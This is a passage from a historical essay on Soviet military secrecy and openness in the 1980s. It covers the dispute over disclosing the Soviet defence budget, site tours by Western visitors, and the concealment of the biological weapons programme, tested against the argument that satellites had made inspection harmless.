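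The idea may also have been too familiar to need stating. Soviet censorship was so strict that officials had to cite NATO or Pentagon figures when they discussed their own armed forces, and the Soviet press usually called the country's newest bomber by its NATO name, Blackjack. The officials and journalists who did this knew that the West was well informed. Some of the diplomats who thought inspection was harmless probably had American satellites in mind. But the idea must have been controversial, since Doronin and Losev were still arguing against versions of it in 1989.

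The evidence that the second premise influenced Soviet leaders is therefore better than the evidence that the first did. Rubanov, Kokeyev and Androsov all wrote that secrecy encouraged the West to fear or exaggerate the Soviet threat, and Gorbachev was at least receptive to the idea that his country frightened its neighbours. No Soviet leader is on record as saying that satellites had left the country little to hide. Even the clear statements of the second premise date from 1988 or later, and most came from officials below the Politburo. The arguments that can be traced to the decisions themselves are that Soviet inspectors would also learn about NATO, that inspection would do little harm, and that a treaty was worth having.

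## The Soviet defence budget: a secret satellites could not reveal

Some internal evidence for the second premise dates from before the INF Treaty, but it concerns the defence budget rather than missiles. From November 1986 to May 1989, Soviet officials argued over whether to reveal how much the country spent on defence. The budget looks like the kind of secret that the strong form of the satellite argument depends on, one that satellites had missed and that the Soviet Union could safely reveal. The United States could count tanks in satellite photographs but could not tell from them what the tanks cost.

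Mark Harrison, an economist at the University of Warwick, reconstructed the dispute from Kataev's papers, which are in the Hoover Institution's archive. His fullest account is an article he wrote for the institution.

### The published figure

In 1980 the Soviet government reported a defence budget of 17.1 billion rubles. This was less than 3 per cent of gross national product (GNP), and less than the population spent on sugar and sweets in state shops. The United States spent about 6 per cent of a much larger GNP on forces of similar strength. The Soviet figure had hardly changed for a decade while the economy grew, so the official share of GNP spent on defence was falling. Harrison (2003), in *How Much Did the Soviets Really Spend on Defence?*, calls the official figure "a transparent lie".

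Soviet leaders seldom published numbers they knew to be false, and usually gave part of the truth or said nothing instead. But they had lied about defence spending once before, during the disarmament talks in Geneva in the early 1930s. By 1932 they were hiding two-thirds of their defence spending under civilian headings. They returned to fairly truthful figures in 1936, when hopes of disarmament had collapsed and the lie no longer served a purpose.

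The later deception probably began in the late 1950s, for the same reason. Soviet diplomats kept proposing that both sides cut their military budgets, and reported Soviet cuts to make the proposals convincing. Yuri Masliukov, who had headed the Soviet commission for the defence industry, later explained with a colleague that the government recorded the cost of weapons and military research as spending on the civilian economy. This left little under "defence" except the upkeep of the forces.

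The Soviet Union lied about its defence budget to look less threatening, but the lie failed because so few people believed it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Puts Military Budget at $119 Billion* (1989), many of the Kremlin's critics took the hidden spending as proof that the Soviet Union was secretly arming for war.

### Western estimates

The CIA ignored the official figure. Its analysts estimated how many weapons, soldiers and other resources the Soviet forces used each year, multiplied each quantity by a dollar price, and converted the result into rubles. Satellites helped a great deal with the quantities but hardly at all with the prices. The Soviet government set weapons prices by decree and paid its conscripts only seven rubles a month. Even good accounts might not have shown how much the Soviets spent on defence. *Rubles, Dollars, and Power* (2018) mentions that a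 team from the American research institute RAND studied the US Air Force budget in the 1950s and could account for only about half of the money, even with the official figures.

SIPRI and several independent scholars worked mainly from published Soviet statistics, adding parts of the civilian budget to the official defence figure. One of the scholars, Dmitri Steinberg, tried to trace hidden payments through the whole Soviet economy. The estimates for 1980 varied widely.

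| Source of the 1980 figure | Billion rubles | Share of GNP |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet budget published at the time | 17.1 | 2.8% |
| SIPRI | 48.7 | 7.9% |
| Soviet budget, recalculated on the 1989 basis | 48.9 | 7.9% |
| Steinberg | 81.2 | 13.1% |
| CIA | 94 | 15.2% |
| Defense Intelligence Agency | 96 to 107 | 15.5% to 17.3% |

A photocopy of a purported secret Soviet report, which reached a British scholar in about 1991, gives an even higher figure for 1980, 165.6 billion rubles. Harrison gave it 21 points out of 40 for authenticity, which he says is about what tossing a coin would give.

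A high estimate of Soviet defence spending did not necessarily mean a high estimate of Soviet forces. A Soviet figure of 50 billion rubles for 1970 came to light that was more than twice the CIA's estimate for that year. The agency raised its estimate and said it had already been correcting its prices. Higher prices made Soviet defence look like a heavier burden but did not increase the estimated size of Soviet forces.

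Two of the CIA's critics, Steven Rosefielde and William Lee, nevertheless drew policy conclusions from high Soviet spending. Rosefielde thought the United States was not preparing adequately for war. Lee thought the Soviet economy was near its limits and that arms control spared it a race only the Americans could afford. Both arguments favoured more American weapons, although Rosefielde saw the Soviet Union as strong and Lee saw it as exhausted.

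### The resolution of November 1986

On 21 November 1986, three months after the Politburo debate on inspection, the party's Central Committee approved a resolution "On Increasing the Openness of the Military Activity of the USSR". The original has not surfaced, but Kataev kept a commentary on it by Oleg Beliakov, the Central Committee secretary for the defence industry. Beliakov reported the foreign ministry's view that openness would let Soviet diplomats go on the offensive in international forums and would "not allow speculation that is inimical to us" about the lack of information.

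Soviet officials therefore linked secrecy to hostile speculation while they were still making policy, well before Rubanov's article of 1988. This supports part of the second premise. But the foreign ministry seems to have wanted to win arguments, and Beliakov's summary does not mention the speculation leading Western governments to build more weapons. In *Secrets, Lies, and Half Truths*, Harrison describes the leaders more generally as regretting the diplomatic damage caused by extreme military secrecy. Their early silence about the Chernobyl nuclear accident that April had added to the damage.

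The Politburo asked two deputy heads of Gosplan (the state planning commission), a deputy head of the KGB, and Marshal Akhromeyev to work out how to carry out the resolution. By April 1987 they had made no progress, and Beliakov reported that Gosplan considered it "impermissible" to publish the true defence budget.

He suggested that they invent one. Officials would look at what the advanced capitalist countries spent per person and as a share of GNP, then construct a suitable Soviet figure. It should include the 20 billion rubles that the government was already admitting to, and as a share of GNP it should be "not worse than the developed capitalist countries". In the Hoover Institution article, Harrison thinks this meant that the Soviet Union should not appear to spend less than those countries, rather than more, because officials feared that the honest figure would be too low.

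### Akhromeyev's objections

Kataev believed the main resistance came from Akhromeyev, and recorded four of his objections. The most important was that the truth would damage Soviet credibility more than the lie. "Who would believe that the USSR had such a small military budget?" Akhromeyev asked. Foreigners would conclude that the Soviet claim to military parity with the United States was a bluff, while Soviet citizens would think their leaders were still deceiving them.

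The total was low partly because the armed forces did not pay the full cost of their weapons. According to Steinberg's figures, the forces paid 34.2 billion rubles for weapons and equipment in 1988, while the defence industry and its suppliers received another 44.7 billion in subsidies. The weapons and equipment therefore cost the economy 78.9 billion rubles, and an official who honestly added up the defence ministry's purchases would have missed more than half of that.

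Akhromeyev also objected that to defend the figure, the government would have to disclose much more about how the whole economy worked. It would need to explain Soviet wages and the cost of materials, and compare the purchasing power of the ruble with that of the dollar.

His third concern was that arms customers would demand better terms if they learned how little Soviet weapons cost to produce. Exporters sold the weapons at world prices and made a good profit.

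Finally, he thought "myths about large outlays" on defence were useful because they explained why Soviet citizens were poor. Like Khrushchev, he saw a disadvantage in correcting Western overestimates, since a lower figure would make the Soviet Union look weaker and deprive the party of an excuse for that poverty.

Akhromeyev's objections were about the country's reputation, its export earnings and the party's standing with its own citizens, not about helping an enemy to attack. Better American satellites would not have eased any of these concerns, because a secret can lose its military value and still be worth keeping for other reasons.

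### Delay and disclosure

In the summer of 1987, officials prepared a memorandum for seven senior leaders to sign, five of them Politburo members. One of the seven was the foreign minister, whose ministry had argued for openness. The memorandum conceded that the published figure lacked credibility and cited CIA estimates that defence spending was 15 to 17 per cent of GNP. But it repeated Akhromeyev's warnings that the true figure was too small to be believed and that publishing it would require further disclosures and hurt exports.

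The proposed compromise was to admit that the published budget covered only the troops' upkeep, military construction and pensions. A complete figure would follow in two or three years, after a reform of Soviet prices. The Central Committee agreed on 6 August, and on 26 August a deputy foreign minister, Vladimir Petrovsky, made the admission publicly. The case for waiting was reasonable, since no total would mean much until weapons had realistic prices, but the reform never took place.

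In January 1989 Gorbachev promised to cut the defence budget by 14.2 per cent, although he had not yet revealed its size. In March his defence minister, Yazov, was still claiming that the military received only 3 per cent of GNP, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Embattled Soviet Economy*. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that actual spending was between 110 and 125 billion rubles. They thought Gorbachev would probably need to cut military research to keep his promise, and said the West had no real way to monitor such cuts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Must Do More to Reach Arms Cut Goal, U.S. Says*.

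On 30 May 1989 Gorbachev told the Congress of People's Deputies, the new legislature, that the defence budget for that year was 77.3 billion rubles. A document in Kataev's papers puts this at 8.4 per cent of GNP, compared with 5.9 per cent for the United States. The figure met both of Beliakov's requirements, since it included the 20.2 billion rubles already published and was a larger share of GNP than the American budget. This match is suspicious but does not prove that officials invented the figure. Harrison thinks the figure was probably better than a half-truth.

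The announcement also had a domestic purpose. Gorbachev wanted the deputies to have some control over the armed forces, and he was promising to spend part of the military budget on living standards instead. *The Soviet Turn Toward Conventional Force Reduction* (Gelman, 1989) describes the definition of the military budget as one of the main points of conflict between Shevardnadze's supporters and the General Staff.

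Akhromeyev, by then an adviser to Gorbachev, assured journalists that this was "an honest figure" and added that "for the first time, we know ourselves what we are spending". According to a Soviet military source, only four people had previously had access to the true total, including the chief of the General Staff, a post Akhromeyev had held. Harrison (2017), in *Secrecy and State Capacity*, concludes that nobody had known it. Officials had hidden so many subsidies in so many places that they could no longer find them all. The strong form of the satellite argument assumes that a government can correct its rival's overestimate, but the Soviet government did not know its own true spending.

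### The Western response

CIA analysts still doubted the Soviet figure after the disclosure, and titled their 1990 paper on the subject *Defense in the 1989 Soviet State Budget: Still Not Credible*. They concluded that the true figure for 1989 could be as high as 130 to 160 billion rubles, more than they had reported to Congress shortly before Gorbachev's speech, although the two estimates may not cover exactly the same things. They accepted 77.3 billion as "a best effort for the present" but suspected that the Soviet government still did not know the full extent of the subsidies.

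Other specialists also doubted the figure. Abraham Becker of RAND said it seemed "quite short". Tsypkin found that it apparently left out military training for teenagers and for students becoming reserve officers, and probably the bunkers from which Soviet leaders would direct a nuclear war. In January 1991 Western experts were still saying that other ministries' budgets contained hidden military costs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Cut ’91 Defense Budget* (1991).

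Akhromeyev had therefore been right that people would not believe the figure and would ask for more information. The Americans could not check Gorbachev's figure as they had checked Khrushchev's troop numbers in 1960. Their own evidence on spending pointed to a higher total, and neither satellites nor inspectors could show which total was correct. This meant the economists' argument for voluntary disclosure did not apply.

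It is also uncertain whether the CIA had been exaggerating. Steinberg went to Moscow in 1990 and 1991 and asked statisticians and former defence industry managers about hidden costs. He could not find enough to raise the total for 1989 above 133 billion rubles. That was just over 15 per cent of GNP, close to what the CIA had estimated for years. Most of the gap between Gorbachev's figure and Steinberg's may be due to subsidies, since adding the 1988 subsidies of 44.7 billion rubles to the announced 77.3 billion gives 122 billion. Gorbachev's figure was closer to what the armed forces paid, while the CIA's was closer to what they cost the country. Subsidised prices may have misled Soviet officials who thought the West was overestimating their spending.

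The day Gorbachev announced the figure, Roy Medvedev, a former dissident and newly elected deputy, told the Los Angeles Times that there had probably always been some intelligence reasons for hiding the budget. He said they had lapsed once the CIA and the Pentagon found other ways to count Soviet planes, tanks and soldiers. He was applying the first premise to the budget, but he had played no part in the decisions of 1986 and 1987. He thought the real reason for the secrecy was that the Soviet government kept everything secret.

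Harrison doubts that the disclosure had much effect on events. He regards it as a necessary but minor step towards the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of July 1991. He thinks the treaty depended more on the Soviet Union revealing the size and location of its forces and letting others verify them.

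## What Moscow opened and what it kept closed

Between 1986 and 1991, Soviet officials decided site by site which military secrets to show foreigners. Their choices can be used to test the satellite argument without relying on what anyone said in a meeting. If Soviet leaders believed the argument, they should have opened the sites that American intelligence already understood or overestimated, and kept closed those that were still hidden and valuable.

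A government that had never thought about satellites might have made many of the same choices out of ordinary caution. The most informative cases are therefore the odd ones, in which Soviet officials refused to show something the Americans already knew about or revealed something the Americans didn't know about.

### Velikhov's tours

Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist close to Gorbachev, arranged many of the early visits. In July 1986 he brought a team from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, to install seismic monitors at the nuclear test site at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. The military strongly opposed this, according to *The Glasnost tours* (Hoffman, 2010), which is based partly on Kataev's papers. The Soviet Union had suspended its nuclear tests, and the Americans agreed to switch off the monitors if it resumed them, so the monitors would not record any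 Soviet tests.

On 7 February 1987 Velikhov made a bolder proposal, suggesting that Gorbachev invite Americans to Sary Shagan, also in Kazakhstan. The Pentagon had claimed that lasers there could attack satellites, and the CIA's deputy director, Robert Gates, had recently repeated the claim. Velikhov wanted the Americans to see that it was false. He was applying the second premise to a single site, more than a year before Rubanov's article. The Central Committee's staff advised against the visit because the Americans would quickly realize how old the equipment was. The Central Committee rejected the proposal on 12 February.

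The strong form of the satellite argument implies that Sary Shagan should have been one of the first sites to open. The Americans had found it and were publicly exaggerating what it could do, and it contained little worth hiding except Soviet backwardness. The staff's objection resembles Akhromeyev's complaint six months earlier that inspectors would see the shameful state of Soviet divisions.

In September 1987 Velikhov got permission to show members of Congress a more incriminating site, the unfinished radar near Krasnoyarsk. Tsypkin dates this visit to 1988, but Hoffman dates it to September 1987, and the newspaper reports Tsypkin cites are from that month. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards. American satellites had shown years before that this one was deep inside Siberia and faced north-east. Kataev had privately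 acknowledged the violation in a December 1986 memorandum.

The visitors took more than a thousand photographs and nobody interfered. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Laser Facility Seen As No Threat* reports that the environmental group's scientists concluded from the distance between the radar's sensors that it was suitable for early warning but not for directing a battle against incoming missiles. Tsypkin dismisses such findings as irrelevant and argues that the radar's position made it suitable only for missile defence. He was wrong about its purpose. The CIA had reported internally in June 1986 that the radar would close a gap in early warning, and that Soviet planners had chosen the wrong place for it because they wanted to save money and be near transport. The agency did not release any of the report until 2000, so Congress and the public probably learned more from the visit than American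 intelligence did.

The Soviet government did not admit the violation until October 1989. In November 1987, Soviet arms control officials, including Shevardnadze, still hoped to get American concessions in exchange for doing something about the radar. Soviet officials had let Americans photograph it, but they still thought a formal admission had bargaining value.

Velikhov finally took Americans to Sary Shagan on 8 July 1989. Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist, found lasers of a kind that Western factories could easily buy and a "computer" wired together from transistor boards. Velikhov said the laser had tracked objects in space the year before, but von Hippel recalled that its operators had tried but never managed to get a reflection from a satellite. Soviet officials would not say when they had built the laser or show the visitors the installations nearby.

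This visit, too, corrected the Pentagon's public claims more than its private estimates. Representative John Spratt said American intelligence experts had doubted the laser threat all along, because they saw no power supply large enough for a weapon. They had voiced their doubts only in classified briefings, according to a newspaper report reproduced in The Living Moon's *Russian Military Outposts*. Von Hippel guessed that the site had probably brought the Pentagon's missile defence programme an extra $10 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Americans Tour Soviet Military Laser Complex*. If he was right, the exaggerated threat did bring in money for weapons, but American secrecy had helped to sustain the exaggeration.

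Three days before the Sary Shagan visit, the same scientists had boarded the cruiser *Slava* at Yalta and measured the radiation from a nuclear-armed cruise missile to find out whether detectors could show if a ship was carrying a warhead. The Soviet hosts had rehearsed for weeks because they feared the Americans would learn too much about the warhead's design. No satellite could have made that measurement, so here Soviet officials risked revealing something that was still secret.

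### Disclosures, refusals and Tsypkin's conditions

Tsypkin describes several other disclosures from these years, most of which told the Americans less.

| What Soviet officials showed or described | What American intelligence already knew | What the visitors learned |
|---|---|---|
| A gas laser at a branch of the Kurchatov Institute, August 1989 | The laser was powerful, but laser weapons were unlikely before the late 1990s | It could blast a sheet of metal but had little direct military use |
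| A command centre for SS-11 missiles, 1989 | The SS-11 was old and Soviet forces were retiring it | The centre was only 20 feet underground, and launch procedures guarded against unauthorized use |
| The aircraft carrier *Tbilisi*, 1989 | It would probably carry Su-27 fighters, and the Pentagon expected it to have catapults | A Soviet admiral said much the same, and added that it was not nuclear-powered |
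| The chemical weapons site at Shikhany | Its location and the commonest Soviet chemical weapons | Little that was new, in Tsypkin's view |

Tsypkin infers what American intelligence knew mainly from the Pentagon's public booklets, and his inferences are not always convincing. He argues that the depth of the SS-11 command centre cannot have been a secret, because the Pentagon had published detailed descriptions of much deeper shelters for the Soviet leadership. But the Americans who visited the centre were surprised by how shallow it was. Their hosts refused to discuss any other type of missile, and the visitors could not tell how many missiles were in the field around them.

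The *Tbilisi*, later renamed *Admiral Kuznetsov*, has a ramp at the bow for launching aircraft and no catapults. Perhaps the reporter or the interpreter misunderstood the admiral. Otherwise, he confirmed a mistaken American belief about the ship.

Tsypkin also calls Shikhany a factory and dates the visit to 1988. Shikhany was mainly a proving ground that the Soviet military had used since 1925, according to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016). Soviet officials had already displayed chemical munitions there to foreign diplomats in October 1987.

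Soviet officials turned down some requests altogether. The congressmen who heard about the *Tbilisi* asked to see the shipyard at Nikolaev where workers were fitting it out, but officials refused. *Jane's Defence Weekly* had already published leaked American satellite photographs of that yard in 1984, with the carrier under construction. Officials also refused a visit to a suspected laser site near Dushanbe in Central Asia, although they insisted that its purpose was peaceful. The site was probably Okno, a group of telescopes for tracking satellites. If so, officials passed up a chance to correct an American overestimate. They may have had good reasons for both refusals, since the yard also built other large warships and the performance of the telescopes was presumably secret. But if the satellite argument is right, they should have been more willing to open places that American intelligence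 knew so well.

Tsypkin concluded that the Soviet government allowed access when:

- Western intelligence already had substantial information about a site or would probably get it;
- disclosure served Soviet interests, for instance by deflating Western estimates or improving the country's image;
- a visit could not help the West reach any definite conclusion about Soviet capabilities beyond what it already knew.

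Tsypkin does not make clear whether a site had to meet all three conditions. Meeting them all would be hard, because a visit that settles nothing is unlikely to lower anyone's estimate. His list also makes the policy look more deliberate than it does in Kataev's papers, which Hoffman used but Tsypkin did not have. In February 1987 the Central Committee refused to open a harmless laser site, but by September Velikhov had permission to show Americans a radar that violated a treaty. The decisions seem to have depended a good deal on how hard Velikhov pushed.

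The main objection to Tsypkin's view that Moscow showed only what was already known is the INF Treaty, which stationed American inspectors at the gates of a working missile factory. Tsypkin argues that the treaty gave away no important secrets, partly because the inspections would last only 13 years, about as long as the Soviet Union took to develop a new weapon. For example, it decided to build the aircraft carrier *Tbilisi* in 1976 and began testing it in 1989. The inspectors would therefore be leaving by the time weapons conceived in 1988 reached the assembly line.

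This is less persuasive for weapons already in production, such as the SS-25, which left through the same gates. The factory and the Soviet offer to let inspectors inside are together better evidence of real openness than most of the tours.

The omissions from the Shikhany display fit Tsypkin's account better. Soviet chemists had been developing a family of more potent nerve agents, later known as Novichok. Some were binary, meaning two less toxic chemicals combine to form the agent shortly before use. The Soviet government did not display or declare these agents. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked at the institute that developed them, exposed the programme in the Moscow press in 1991 and 1992.

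### The biological weapons programme

The largest secret the Soviet government kept was its biological weapons programme. According to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), the Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the programme at the end of 1971. A few months later the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such weapons. A British draft of the treaty had provided for on-site inspection, but the American and Soviet negotiators removed that provision.

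The programme eventually had 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, many of them under Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization. At least seven or eight plants were ready for a major war, and together they could have begun producing thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of being ordered to. By 1990 Soviet scientists had tested 13 agents and the means of delivering them. The bombers that would have carried them could not reach the continental United States apart from Alaska, so Leitenberg thinks the targets must have been in Europe and China.

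American analysts had photographs of the main test site before there were any satellites. They had suspected Vozrozhdeniya Island in the Aral Sea since 1951, when they received a report by a former German intelligence officer. Lexow and Hoptman describe high-altitude photographs from 1957 in *The Enigma of Soviet BW*, an article for a CIA journal. The photographs showed more than 150 buildings, including barracks for about 1,400 people, a walled compound that looked like a laboratory, and five outlying sites, each with a tower.

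The island was the Soviet Union's main open-air site for testing biological weapons. Its layout suggested a military base, but the analysts could not establish what it was for. The apparent grids for measuring how agents spread were smaller than those at known test ranges, and there was no proper airstrip. People seemed to be living on a smaller island directly downwind, which should have ruled out tests with live germs. Lexow and Hoptman concluded that there was no firm evidence of an offensive programme, and they thought an advanced one would have come to light by then.

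Better cameras could not have settled the question at most of the other sites. The equipment that grows bacteria for vaccines can also grow them for weapons, and all of it is indoors. Nearly half of Biopreparat's official work was civilian, and many of its facilities did both civilian and military work.

In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 68 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and it argued with the American government about the outbreak until the 1990s, according to the National Security Archive. The Defense Intelligence Agency had greatly overestimated the number of SS-20s, but it was right in the 1980s when it accused the Soviet Union of going far beyond what the treaty allowed. Christopher Davis, who joined Britain's defence intelligence staff in 1987, recalls in Frontline's *Dr. Christopher Davis* that others poured "a lot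 of cold water" on such worries. American intelligence on the programme was fairly meagre throughout the decade, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a summary of a book by Leitenberg and Zilinskas.

The breakthrough came from a defector. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, fled to Britain in late October 1989 and described an enormous programme that included genetically engineered germs. (Zilinskas puts his defection in March, but Leitenberg and Hoffman both give October.)

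Soviet leaders had been discussing what to do about the programme since November 1986, the month the Central Committee approved its resolution on military openness. Leitenberg reports that they planned to destroy the stockpiles and keep the rest of the programme. Even the destruction apparently did not begin until late 1989.

In January 1990 the foreign ministry suggested exchanging some information with the Americans about Sverdlovsk and other biological questions. Yazov, who had called for military openness only a month earlier, objected that this would contradict the Soviet Union's claim that it had never had biological weapons. The foreign ministry backed down the next day (Hoffman, 2010, *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*).

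On 14 May the British and American ambassadors delivered a joint protest in private. The next day Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for the defence industry, sent Gorbachev a selective account of the programme. Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen later times when Western leaders and officials raised the matter with Gorbachev or Shevardnadze. Gorbachev repeatedly denied that the programme existed. Although Shevardnadze publicly criticised secrecy, he went to a meeting with the American secretary of state in August 1990 with the prepared line "We have no biological weapons."

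The KGB's chairman, Vladimir Kryuchkov, may have favoured a different course. In his memoir *Biohazard*, Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, recalls hearing from a KGB colleague about a memorandum by Kryuchkov. Kryuchkov reportedly argued that Pasechnik's defection had ended the programme's secrecy, so the government should close the production lines and open the sites, which would also force the Americans to open theirs. This is very close to the satellite argument, except that a defector had exposed the secret. The evidence is weak, because Alibek heard of the memorandum second-hand and is vague about dates. He says he agreed with Kryuchkov, partly because Biopreparat could return to full capacity within three or four months as long as it kept its germ strains.

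The army and most of Biopreparat's leaders rejected the idea. In May 1990 Gorbachev's office issued a decree that Alibek had drafted to end Biopreparat's offensive work, but someone had added a paragraph requiring the organization to keep its plants ready for production.

### The visits of January 1991

That autumn the three governments agreed to visit one another's suspected sites. The Soviet government let its own biological weapons officials choose which ones to open. The general in charge of the military programme told Alibek that "no foreigner is getting into our military sites". Biopreparat's director then asked Alibek which of its roughly forty facilities they could "sacrifice". They chose four, including Pasechnik's old institute, where they had already removed the evidence of weapons research.

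Alibek escorted the visitors in January 1991 and describes the delaying tactics with some pride. The bus driver had instructions not to hurry, and the directors gave long speeches and served plenty of drink. Staff warned the visitors that entering certain laboratories might mean weeks in quarantine, although Alibek had ordered two of the institutes disinfected beforehand. At Vector, a virus institute in Siberia, the hosts kept the visitors on the ground floor, away from the smallpox and Ebola work upstairs. Alibek was relieved that the visitors had brought no equipment for detecting viral DNA.

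At Obolensk, south of Moscow, Davis took out a map and pointed to the building that housed the institute's newest chamber for explosive tests. Alibek assumed the map came from satellite photographs, because Pasechnik could not have known about the building. A Soviet scientist claimed first that he had lost the key to one of its rooms, and then that the light bulb had burned out. When Davis switched on a flashlight, the scientist tried to grab it. Davis eventually saw that fragments had dented the walls, and said that someone had been setting off explosives there. His guide said the builders' hammers had made the dents. If Alibek was right about the map, satellite photographs led Davis to the building, but he had to go inside to find out what it was for.

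Biopreparat told its superiors that the visitors were suspicious but could prove nothing. According to Hoffman, the visitors went home more convinced than before that a massive programme existed.

By then the British and Americans knew far more about the programme than they had in 1988, but Soviet leaders still would not admit to it. The formula for the value of openness assumes that disclosing a secret does less harm once the rival probably knows it. That is reasonable for the position of a missile base, which is no easier to attack after its owner confirms it. But much of the harm from disclosing an illegal programme comes from the public admission, which Soviet leaders could avoid as long as Western governments complained in private. Zilinskas argues that the biological programme was classified even more highly than the nuclear one because it was illegal. It was also larger than most Western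 analysts had believed, so the truth would have made the Soviet Union look more dangerous.

Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed and agreed to give access to military laboratories. By April 1994 British and American experts had visited five sites in Russia under that agreement, none of them military, according to a minister's answer in Hansard (1994). The talks ended in 1996, and Leitenberg reported in 2014 that the three main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders. Coe and Vaynman cite Leitenberg and Zilinskas's finding that the United States passed up a chance to inspect Russian laboratories routinely, mainly to keep inspectors out of American laboratories that worked on defences against biological weapons.

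## Other explanations of the Soviet turn

American satellites had been photographing the Soviet Union for 26 years when the Politburo agreed, in August 1986, to let foreign inspectors visit Soviet troops. Soviet policy changed within three years of Gromyko's remark about peeking through the neighbour's fence. American satellites did not change comparably in that time. If anything, coverage got worse, because launch failures in August 1985 and April 1986 destroyed a KH-11 and the last of the Hexagons. Satellites alone therefore cannot explain the timing of the change.

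Soviet policy before 1986 also fits the satellite argument poorly. Coe and Vaynman note that the Soviet Union accepted on-site inspection in Antarctica in 1959, where inspectors posed no threat to its military secrets. In the early 1960s, Soviet negotiators agreed in principle to inspections of suspected underground nuclear tests. The Americans wanted more visits than the Soviets would allow, and the 1963 treaty did not cover underground tests. Soviet leaders were willing to discuss a few inspections on their own territory when Corona was new, but offered hardly any over the next two decades, while satellite photographs improved.

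### Satellites as a necessary condition

A defender of the satellite argument can accept all this. Satellites may have made inspection safe long before any Soviet leader was willing to allow it. The change would then have had to wait for Gorbachev, and perhaps for the Chernobyl accident of April 1986, which weakened the case for secrecy.

Technology does sometimes have an important effect only after political conditions change. *The Significance of Strategic Foresight in Verification Technologies*, a case study from an American nuclear weapons laboratory, finds that this happened with the methods for verifying the INF Treaty, which existed before negotiators raised the subject. The delay was a few years in that case, but at least fourteen for satellites, counting from 1972, when the Soviet government accepted them as a means of verification in SALT I.

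The reply is convincing for missile silos. Under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991, inspectors could visit bases whose missiles would stay in service. If the Americans had not already known where the silos were, the visits would have given them a list of targets, as Soviet officials had feared since 1955. But Moscow opened other sites before the silos. Satellites had not shown the disorder in Soviet divisions that Akhromeyev wanted to hide, and they could not see into a missile canister at Votkinsk. The SS-20 bases were easier to photograph, but they would soon have no missiles to protect.

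The Americans insisted on inspectors in the INF talks partly because satellites could not reveal enough. The INF missiles were smaller than those in the silos that SALT I had limited, and they travelled on mobile launchers. Kenneth Adelman, the head of the American arms control agency, said in June 1987 that crews could move these launchers at night and conceal them far more easily. In the satellite argument, by contrast, inspectors become acceptable because satellites have already revealed so much.

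### What Gorbachev wanted from a treaty

Soviet economic growth fell from an average of 4.0 per cent a year between 1966 and 1975 to 2.2 per cent in the early 1980s, according to the CIA's *Gorbachev and the Military* (1987), a secret assessment from two months before the INF Treaty was signed. CIA analysts calculated that military spending would have reached nearly 20 per cent of GNP by the mid-1980s if it had kept growing at its earlier rate. In July 1985 Gorbachev reportedly told senior officers in Minsk to conserve resources, and outlined a strategy for using arms control to lighten the defence burden. The analysts thought he wanted "breathing room" to rebuild Soviet industry.

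The need for treaties would supply the separate motive that the weak form of the satellite argument requires.

The timing is again a problem, because growth had slowed in the mid-1970s and the leaders who presided over the slowdown kept refusing inspectors. In 1983 they walked out of the missile talks. The INF Treaty also did not promise large savings, since the Soviet Union had already built the missiles and would have to pay to destroy them. The CIA believed that past investment had given the defence industry the capacity to make most of the weapons the armed forces expected to buy through 1989. Its analysts conceded that they knew about Kremlin debates largely from secondary sources. Economic weakness is a good explanation of why Gorbachev wanted arms control, but it does little to explain why he accepted inspection in 1986 in particular.

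Political calculations fit the dates more closely. In February 1987, Yakovlev urged a separate agreement on intermediate-range missiles in a memorandum that was mainly about American domestic politics. According to the National Security Archive, he also argued that a major new proposal would offset the damage to the Soviet image when nuclear testing resumed. The first Soviet test after the moratorium took place the day after he wrote the memorandum, as the Politburo met to approve seeking a separate agreement.

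The Pershing II missile gave Soviet leaders a more specific reason to want a treaty. The United States began deploying it in West Germany in late 1983, and it could reach Soviet targets very quickly. Savranskaya and Blanton write that Soviet officials considered it the ultimate weapon for killing a country's leaders at the start of a war. American specialists thought its range and accuracy were too limited for that, but neither Gorbachev nor his generals believed them.

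Fear of the Pershing II may be the best single explanation of the INF Treaty. It explains why the Soviet military supported a treaty under which the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States. But it cannot explain the Stockholm agreement, which removed no missiles, or the American seismic monitors that Velikhov brought to Semipalatinsk in July 1986.

### Fear of the West and control of the generals

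A government that no longer expects an attack has less to fear from any kind of inspector, so this explanation can account for Stockholm and Semipalatinsk as well as the INF Treaty. In the formula for the value of openness, V, the harm from disclosure, would be lower.

Some of the change in Soviet thinking came from the military. By the mid-1970s General Staff planners had realized that a nuclear war in Europe would make their war plans impossible to carry out. Soviet doctrine called for advances of 150 kilometres a day, but the planners' studies found that troops on a nuclear battlefield could not cover even 50, and that most of them would die of radiation poisoning. By early 1987 Gorbachev and his closest advisers had also largely stopped fearing that the Strategic Defense Initiative would become a first-strike weapon. Savranskaya and Blanton attribute this partly to Velikhov and other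 scientists, who doubted that the system would work, and partly to the trust built at the Geneva and Reykjavik summits with Reagan.

It is hard to tell whether trust was a cause or a result of the Soviet decision to accept inspection. The Politburo accepted inspection of troops two months before the Reykjavik summit, so the trust that followed the summit cannot explain that decision. Jack Matlock, the American ambassador in Moscow, described the new Soviet position on verification as a symbol of growing trust, and inspection probably created some of that trust too.

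Gorbachev may have wanted inspectors partly as a check on his own generals. The CIA traced his campaign to control the military to his first hours in office, when he excluded senior officers from the funeral of his predecessor, Konstantin Chernenko. He later ended the military's traditional monopoly on arms control expertise. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on a dissertation by Elizabeth Charles, suggest that inspection gave him greater oversight of the armed forces and the weapons industry. If so, some of the politicians who heard Akhromeyev warn that foreigners would "see all that shame" may have taken it as a reason to favour inspection.

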